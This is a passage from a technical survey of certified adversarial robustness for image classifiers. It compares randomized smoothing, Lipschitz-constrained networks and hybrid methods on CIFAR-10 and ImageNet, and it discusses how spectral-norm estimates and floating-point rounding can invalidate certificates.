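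To isolate the effect of exactness, they certified the same kind of model by sampling on the task of telling 1s from 5s. The ACR was 33.1% higher with exact probabilities than with 100,000 samples. Sampling error makes less difference for most neural networks. It matters more here because many of these inputs have class probabilities so close to 1 that their radius exceeds $3.8\sigma$, the largest that sampling can certify.

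In double precision, a probability within about $10^{-16}$ of 1 rounds to 1, and the probit of 1 is infinite. To avoid this error, a program has to compute the small probability of the losing class instead and round it up.

For each categorical feature, such as a person's occupation, the program finds the largest change the feature could make to the ensemble's score. It adds up the largest few of these changes and shifts the distribution by the total before computing the probability. The certificate then covers a limited number of changed categories together with an L2 perturbation of the numerical features. On a data set that predicts income from census records, balanced accuracy was 34.3% at L2 radius 1.0 with one category changed, compared with 14.5% at the same radius for a model that used only the numerical features.

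The method covers single decision trees but not ensembles of them. Because each tree uses several features, different trees share features, and their outputs are not independent. The method does not cover deep networks for the same reason, since every unit in the second layer depends on many of the same pixels.

### Approximating the Gaussian average in one pass

For a deep network, one can approximate the Gaussian average $\bar h(x)$ with a formula or a second network whose output $v(x)$ is deterministic. This output alone does not provide a deterministic certificate, because the Lipschitz bound holds for $\bar h$, not for $v$. Transferring the bound to $v$ requires a proven limit $\eta$ on the difference between $v$ and $\bar h$, at the input and throughout the ball around it.

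Suppose there are two classes and such a limit exists. The true average at $x$ is at least $v(x) - \eta$. The approximation still favours the same class wherever the true average exceeds $1/2 + \eta$. By the probit lemma, this holds within

$$R = \sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(v(x)-\eta\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\tfrac12+\eta\big)\Big).$$

At $v(x) = 0.95$, the radius is $1.64\sigma$ with no error, $1.53\sigma$ with an error of $\eta = 0.01$, and $1.16\sigma$ with $\eta = 0.05$. A moderate error would be tolerable if someone could prove its size.

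Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, train a second network to play the part of $v$. They start from the fact that Gaussian averaging solves the heat equation, which describes how differences in temperature even out over time. The base classifier is the initial temperature, and its average at noise level $\sigma$ is the temperature one unit of time later. A standard way to solve this equation takes $n$ short steps, and each step minimizes a loss with a penalty on the gradient:

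$$f^{k+1} = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac12\|v(x)-f^k(x)\|_2^2 + \kappa\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\|\nabla v(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The first term keeps the new network close to the previous one, the second flattens it, and the factor $\kappa$ adjusts the balance between them. Campbell and colleagues started from an ordinary trained network and took five steps, without using the original labels. On CIFAR-10, this took five times as long as training the original network, and prediction needs a single pass.

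This network approximates the true average with several errors, some of which are harmless. Five exact steps would be equivalent to averaging over Gaussian noise with a random variance, and the maximum possible slope of that average is only 8% higher than that of the true average. The printed loss corresponds to noise of variance $2\kappa\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. With the CIFAR-10 settings, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.1. This would be safe, since more noise gives a smaller Lipschitz constant.

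The serious error is that the equivalence assumes a perfect minimizer over inputs spread evenly through the whole space, whereas the actual training loss covers only the training images and points very close to them. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.5 units from the original, so the network can fit the loss well without matching the base classifier's outputs at that distance. Campbell and colleagues do not bound the resulting $\eta$.

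They computed their certified accuracies by running the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues on the new network, leaving out only the first small sample that guesses the most likely class. The resulting radius applies to a further average of the new network over noise, so it does not certify the single pass that a user would run. Because of the sampling, certifying a CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card still took 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.41 for ordinary smoothing, while prediction alone fell from 0.040 to 0.008 seconds.

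By this measure, the retrained network certified more CIFAR-10 images than a network trained with noise. It did worse on ImageNet, where Campbell and colleagues had to stop training early. The results are therefore evidence that gradient penalties are a good way to train a base classifier for smoothing, but not that they provide a deterministic certificate.

They also derive the linear radius of a Gaussian average. The formula is correct, but its proof contains two mistakes that cancel. It uses the doubled Lipschitz constant from the first lemma of Salman and colleagues, then lets only one of the two competing scores change. When applied to the retrained network, the formula is missing $\eta$, as before.

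Another approach leaves the network unchanged and calculates how noise passes through it. If the input to a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the output has mean $W\mu + b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. Formulas also exist for the mean and covariance of a ReLU's output when its input is normally distributed. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) applies these rules layer by layer to calculate the effect of random weights in Bayesian neural networks. The same calculation would apply to random inputs.

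The weak point is the assumption that values inside the network are normally distributed. With Gaussian noise on the image, the inputs to the first ReLU layer are normal, but its outputs are not. If a ReLU receives a standard Gaussian input, half of its outputs are exactly zero and none are negative, whereas a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts a quarter of its probability below zero. The 2018 paper relies on the central limit theorem, by which sums of many weakly dependent terms are nearly normal. But in a trained network with fixed weights, the terms share the same pixel noise and may depend on each other strongly. An error in one layer also distorts the means and covariances that enter the next.

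A certificate could avoid assuming normality in the last step by using Cantelli's inequality. If the lead of class A over its only rival has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under noise, the inequality guarantees that A wins with probability at least $m^2/(m^2+v)$, whatever the lead's distribution. For a lead whose mean is twice its standard deviation, the guaranteed probability is 0.80 and the radius is $0.84\sigma$. Assuming normality would give 0.977 and $2\sigma$, so more than half of that larger radius depends on an unverified assumption. Even the smaller radius requires proven bounds on $m$ and $v$, which the layer-by-layer formulas do not provide beyond the first ReLU.

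The 2026 paper on Laplace-bridged smoothing uses a linear approximation, and the same question applies to its error at the noisy inputs. Among the methods here that work with any deep network, only those that use specially structured noise compute their averages exactly. These are the methods for L1 and fractional distances and for patches.

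## How hybrids compare with the best single methods

No exact smoothing method reaches useful L2 radii on images, so the single methods to compare with a hybrid in that norm are Lipschitz networks and smoothing by sampling. Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of combining the two. A fair test would use the same data, model size, norm, number of noisy copies, failure probability, method of choosing $\sigma$ and radius formula throughout.

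### What a fair test holds fixed

Several of these settings change certified accuracy more than the hybrids do. The table pairs published results that differ mainly in one setting. The first three rows come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which presents Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The last two concern the diffusion-denoised model of Carlini and colleagues.

| What changes | Data set and radius | Before | After |
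|---|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic training images | CIFAR-10, 0.28 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Making the network four times as wide | ImageNet (400 classes), 1.0 | 22.9% | 30.0% |
| Using all 1,000 classes instead of 400 | ImageNet, 1.0 | 30.0% | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuning the classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 58.3% | 65.5% |
| Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 28.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, SPLITZ leads its best listed rival by 3.4 points, and LVM-RS improves on its baseline by 2.4 points. Extra data, a larger network or a fine-tuned classifier could give a hybrid gains of this size even if combining randomized smoothing with Lipschitz certification had no benefit.

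The choice of baseline matters just as much. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, SPLITZ beats the original smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues by 21.2 points, but it beats MACER, which trains a single smoothed network for a large certified radius, by only 5.2. Better training of a single smoothed network therefore accounts for 16 of the 21.2 points.

Results in different norms are not directly comparable, even at the same radius. The L1 ball of radius 0.5 lies inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5, so an L1 certificate covers fewer perturbations. Exact splitting noise certifies 72% at L1 radius 0.5, but this does not make it better than a method that certifies a lower percentage at L2 radius 0.5.

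The number of noisy copies matters most near the largest radius that sampling can certify. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, that limit is 1.60 for 10,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000. A baseline that uses 10,000 copies therefore has zero certified accuracy at radius 1.75, however good its network is. Relaxing $\alpha$ to 0.01 raises the limit for 10,000 copies only to about 1.65.

The choice of radius formula can also determine which method does better in a comparison. Delattre and colleagues tested their joint bound only against smoothing's linear radius, and part of the gain from LVM-RS may come from the two-class formula.

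Headline percentages need careful reading. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports a 17.1% advantage on ImageNet at radius 1.0, but this is a relative gain. The increase is 7 points, from 41.0% to 48.0%. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 8% at the same radius, which is in points (from 14.2% to 22.4%), but they compare a network of 2 billion parameters with one of 51 million.

### The strongest Lipschitz networks

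Most Lipschitz networks compute their orthogonal matrices from unconstrained parameters, which slows training. LipNeXt updates the matrices directly. Each step multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$. This exponential is a rotation, so the product stays orthogonal. Because $A$ is small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough.

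LipNeXt also has no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, each block shifts some channels by one position and leaves the others in place. The shift does not change the norm of the feature vector. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels, and an activation function takes the absolute value of some of them. No step increases distances, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

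Its main rival, BRONet, comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). BRONet keeps convolutions and uses the Fourier transform to make most of them orthogonal. Its first layer, and six more on ImageNet, are only regularized towards a small Lipschitz constant, because this worked better in training.

LipNeXt and BRONet were both tested at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certifies 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9% of images at these radii. BRONet, with 68 million, certifies 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5%. LipNeXt, the newer design, therefore certifies 0.6 to 3.4 points more at a similar size.

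Enlarging LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raises the first figure to 73.2% but lowers the last to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small data set and add images from a diffusion model to prevent it. With those images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%.

### The latest denoiser-based smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by Sun, Mao and Vechev, also builds on diffusion denoising. One smoothed model chooses the noise level for an image, and a second classifies the image at that level. The "DRS" rows in the tables of Dhar and colleagues refer to an earlier method by Xia and colleagues, which has a similar name but splits the image into two smaller inputs.

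The new system offers one program for small and large radii. This is a different goal from the highest accuracy at each radius, for which researchers usually pick the best $\sigma$ separately. On ImageNet, the picked results of the diffusion-denoised baseline are higher at all five radii in the paper's table:

| Program | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
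| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

But nobody can run the picked results as a single program. A user who needs some protection at radius 2.0 has to choose between the last two rows. Of these, the adaptive system scores 7 points lower than the other at that radius but 18 points higher on clean accuracy. Compared with $\sigma = 0.5$, it scores at most 4.4 points lower up to radius 1.5 and 17 points higher at radius 2.0.

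The case for the adaptive system is weaker on CIFAR-10. It certifies 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 34.2% at radius 0.75, while a fixed noise level of 0.5 certifies 49.5% and 38.2%, even though only the adaptive system has a fine-tuned classifier. At radius 1.75, the adaptive system certifies 8.8% and the fixed level certifies none. Both used 10,000 noisy copies, so the zero reflects the sampling limit described above and might rise with more copies.

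*Dual Randomized Smoothing* compares its method with the diffusion-denoised baseline and one other adaptive method. It describes two more denoiser-based systems, both from 2023, as state of the art at small radii but does not test them, so its results do not show which smoothing system is strongest.

### The methods side by side

The next table compares the hybrids with both kinds of single method. Smoothing and hybrid figures use the best noise level at each radius, except for the adaptive system. Ranges and inequalities are bounds inferred from a model's results at nearby radii, since certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. A dash means no useful figure or bound is available. The networks differ in size, and all the smoothing results with extra data use large pretrained models.

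| Method | Extra data | Figures from | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz: LipNeXt | No | Hu and colleagues | 58.8–73.2% | ≤ 43.3% | – | 22.4–41.2% | 22.4% | – |
| Lipschitz: LipNeXt | Yes | Hu and colleagues | 68.6–81.7% | ≤ 55.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Lipschitz: BRONet | Yes | Hu and colleagues, reprinted | 67.4–78.3% | ≤ 54.5% | – | ≤ 40.7% | – | – |
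| Smoothing: original | No | Zhong and Tandon, reprinted | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | ≥ 37.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| Smoothing: MACER | No | Zhong and Tandon, reprinted | ≥ 59.0% | 59.0% | 38.0% | ≥ 31.0% | ≥ 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Smoothing: diffusion-denoised | Yes | Zhong and Tandon, reprinted | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | ≥ 54.3% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Smoothing: same, not fine-tuned | Yes | Delattre and colleagues | 74.4% | 58.3% | 29.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.5% |
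| Smoothing: adaptive noise level | Yes | *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | 57.5% | 45.3% | 17.8–34.2% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hybrid: SPLITZ | No | Zhong and Tandon | 71.3% | 63.2% | 43.2% | ≥ 43.2% | 43.2% | 31.2% |
| Hybrid: DRT ensemble | No | Zhong and Tandon, reprinted | ≥ 60.2% | 60.2% | 39.8% | ≥ 39.8% | ≥ 39.8% | 30.4% |
| Hybrid: LVM-RS | Yes | Delattre and colleagues | 76.2% | 60.2% | 32.4% | 69.8% | 53.9% | 27.4% |
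| Hybrid: HyCAS | None stated | Dhar and colleagues | 70.1% | 56.7% | 36.8% | 55.6% | 41.1% | 24.8% |

The clearest lead for a hybrid is on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, where SPLITZ reaches 43.2% certified accuracy without extra data. That is 5.2 points more than MACER and 7.7 more than the fine-tuned denoising model. The denoising model leads SPLITZ by 2.3 points at radius 0.5 and 8 points at 0.25. On ImageNet, SPLITZ is 11 points behind the denoising model at radius 1.0 and 1.7 points ahead at 2.0. If each accuracy was measured on 1,000 images, its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the result at 2.0 is close to a tie.

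LVM-RS improves on its baseline at every radius in the table, but it remains below the fine-tuned version of that baseline on CIFAR-10 and slightly below the reprinted ImageNet figures. Fine-tuning the classifier could be combined with choosing a better simplex map, but there is no result for the two together. The LVM-RS certificates also apply to a classifier chosen for each image, not to the program as a whole.

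HyCAS trails SPLITZ on CIFAR-10 at all three radii, and the printed proof does not establish the Lipschitz constant on which its larger radii depend. Its advantage over ordinary smoothing on ImageNet also looks overstated. Dhar and colleagues report that smoothing's certified accuracy falls from 48.7% at radius 0.25 to zero at 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$, and from 28.7% at 0.75 to zero at 1.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$. Sampling limits cannot explain these zeros, since even 1,000 noisy copies of an image allow radii up to about 0.61 and 1.23, respectively.

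Zhong and Tandon's table has almost the same accuracies at twice the radius, which fits the limits, so the misplaced columns seem to be in Dhar and colleagues' table. With the smoothing baseline corrected, HyCAS's lead at radius 1.0 would be about 4 points instead of 41.

Lipschitz networks are the hardest to compare because their CIFAR-10 results are usually reported at different radii from those used for other methods. At radius 0.25, the certified accuracy of LipNeXt with extra data is between 68.6% and 81.7%, and linear interpolation between its two nearest results gives about 72%. That would be level with SPLITZ and below the fine-tuned denoising model. At radius 0.5, LipNeXt cannot exceed 55.8%, so SPLITZ and the denoising model are both well ahead.

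On ImageNet, both kinds of method report results at radius 1.0. The largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images there, compared with 37% for the original smoothing of 2019 and 54.3% for the denoising model. Smoothing also leads at smaller radii. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at radius 0.14, while the denoising model certifies 69.6% even at radius 0.5. Lipschitz networks have improved with size, but smoothing still certifies far more images on ImageNet.

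No published test applies the ramp bound to LipNeXt or BRONet, although this would need only their Lipschitz constants and ordinary noise samples. No published test compares SPLITZ with smoothing at the matching effective noise level either. Both tests would show the value of a hybrid more directly than any row of the table.

### Forward passes and restrictions on the model

| Method | Noisy or clean passes per CIFAR-10 certificate | Restriction on the model |
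|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, BRONet | 1 | Every layer needs a known Lipschitz bound |
| Smoothing, LVM-RS | About 100,000 | None |
| Adaptive noise level | About 20,000, half for each smoothed model | None |
| SPLITZ | 1 through the first part, about 100,000 through the rest | Bounded first part with clipped activations |
| Ensemble of three | About 300,000 | None |
| Joint bound | 10,000 | The whole network needs a Lipschitz bound |

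The counts come from the published experiments and are not minimum requirements. The adaptive system has a lower total than ordinary smoothing because it uses 10,000 copies per model instead of 100,000. With the same number of copies, it takes 22.58 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 14.07 seconds for a fixed noise level.

On ImageNet, the denoising model passes each noisy copy of an image through a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier, while the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt needs only one pass per image. Smoothing's slow certification also limits how well researchers can measure accuracy. Hu and colleagues point out that most smoothing experiments use at most 1,000 test images for this reason.

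A larger model can train faster than a smaller one. On eight H100 graphics cards, a LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, with 86 million, took 10.5, partly because its Fourier-based convolutions need complex numbers. Before training begins, the adaptive smoothing system must find a suitable noise level for each ImageNet training image, which took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

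Every method in the table has at least one drawback. SPLITZ relaxes the Lipschitz constraint on most of the network but still needs nearly all of the sampling. The joint bound requires both the constraint and the sampling, so it is worthwhile only if its larger radius outweighs both.

### What a hybrid's guarantee depends on

A sampled hybrid needs a valid confidence bound on the class probabilities and a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With $\alpha = 0.001$, sampling error produces at most one false certificate per thousand inputs on average. But if the Lipschitz bound for a split network is 5% too low, every radius computed from it is about 5% too large, and drawing more noisy copies does not correct this.

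*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a detector's success against attacks can exceed its formal guarantees. The detector rejects suspicious inputs and uses a local estimate of the Lipschitz constant. On one CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every successful attack within the stated distance, but the estimate was large enough for a formal guarantee in only 62–82% of those cases.

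Power iteration, the usual algorithm for spectral norms, also produces an estimate that can be too low. It starts with a random vector $v$, multiplies it repeatedly by $W^\top W$ and measures how much $W$ stretches the result. Repeated multiplication turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. But for every non-zero vector,

$$\frac{\|Wv\|_2}{\|v\|_2} \le \|W\|_2,$$

so stopping early gives a lower bound on the spectral norm, while a certificate needs an upper bound.

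The error can be large when many directions have nearly the same stretch. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and 99 others by 1.9, and the starting vector has equal components in all of them. After five steps, the estimate is 1.903. This is 5% too low, but across 20 such layers the product is 63% too low, and the reported radius is 2.7 times the radius that the correct product would give. In some networks the product bound is loose enough to offset this error, but a network designed to make the product tight leaves little margin for it.

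A safer algorithm, Gram iteration, repeatedly squares $W^\top W$ and uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \big\|(W^\top W)^m\big\|_F^{1/(2m)}.$$

The inequality holds for every $m$ because a Frobenius norm is never smaller than a spectral norm. In the example, five squarings give $m = 32$ and a bound of 2.002. Fewer squarings give a larger but still valid bound.

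Power iteration can also give a valid probabilistic bound if its starting vector is a standard Gaussian. The component of $v$ along the most stretched direction is smaller than $\tau$ in absolute value with probability at most $0.8\tau$. Otherwise,

$$\|W\|_2 \le \left(\frac{\|(W^\top W)^t v\|_2}{\tau}\right)^{1/(2t)}.$$

With 200 steps and a failure probability of 0.001, this bound would typically be about 1.7% too high in the example. In a hybrid, that failure probability adds to $\alpha$. This approach would suit a single bounded layer better than a deep network, where the layers' excesses multiply.

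These problems affect published software, including the certifier in which Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors. They pointed out that power iteration does not guarantee a correct bound, and wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the program is correct.

### Rounding errors in networks and noise

Orthogonal layers avoid the need to estimate spectral norms, but only if the stored matrices are really orthogonal. LipNeXt's shortened exponential breaks this slightly. For the smallest updates, the program uses $I + A + A^2/2$, which stretches a direction that should rotate by an angle $\theta$ by a factor of

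$$\sqrt{1+\theta^4/4}.$$

The program limits the size of $A$, which keeps the stretch to at most about two parts in ten million per step. These errors accumulate, so Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

Low-precision arithmetic can cause larger errors. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Rounding two scores in that range can change their margin by up to 0.0625 and the certified radius by up to 0.044, nearly a third of the common test radius of 36/255. Training in bfloat16 doesn't make the certificates wrong if certification uses higher precision and bounds the norms of the final matrices. If a network had 32 blocks of two matrices, and each matrix had a spectral norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the errors would multiply and make the certified radii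 6.6% too large.

A less obvious weakness of smoothing is that its theorem assumes real-valued Gaussian noise, under which two nearby inputs can produce almost the same noisy copies. If a random number generator returns only multiples of 0.001, the certificate can be wrong. Noisy copies of a pixel at 0.5 are then also multiples of 0.001, while noisy copies of a pixel at 0.5004 are not. A base classifier could use the last digits to label every copy of the first input A and every copy of the second B. The sampling procedure would give A the largest possible radius at the first input, even though the input 0.0004 away is labeled B.

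Floating-point numbers are more finely and unevenly spaced, but rounding can still leave such traces. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2023), Voráček and Hein gave a case where the certified radius was 1.26 but there was an adversarial example at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network is unlikely to learn to detect rounding errors, but the smoothing theorem guarantees safety for any base classifier, including one designed to exploit them.

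The remedy is to put all noisy copies on one fixed grid and draw them with the correct probabilities. Rounding then becomes part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies. Voráček and Hein developed such a method for quantized images and found that it gave very similar certificates at almost the same speed.

SPLITZ adds noise to features, which are not multiples of 1/255, so it would need to round them first. Rounding $m$ features to multiples of $h$ can increase the distance between two feature vectors by at most $h\sqrt m$. The valid radius for a given ball is then the smaller of the ball's size and

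$$\frac{R_z - h\sqrt m}{L(\gamma)}.$$

For 16,384 features and a grid spacing of one millionth, the correction to $R_z$ is 0.000128.
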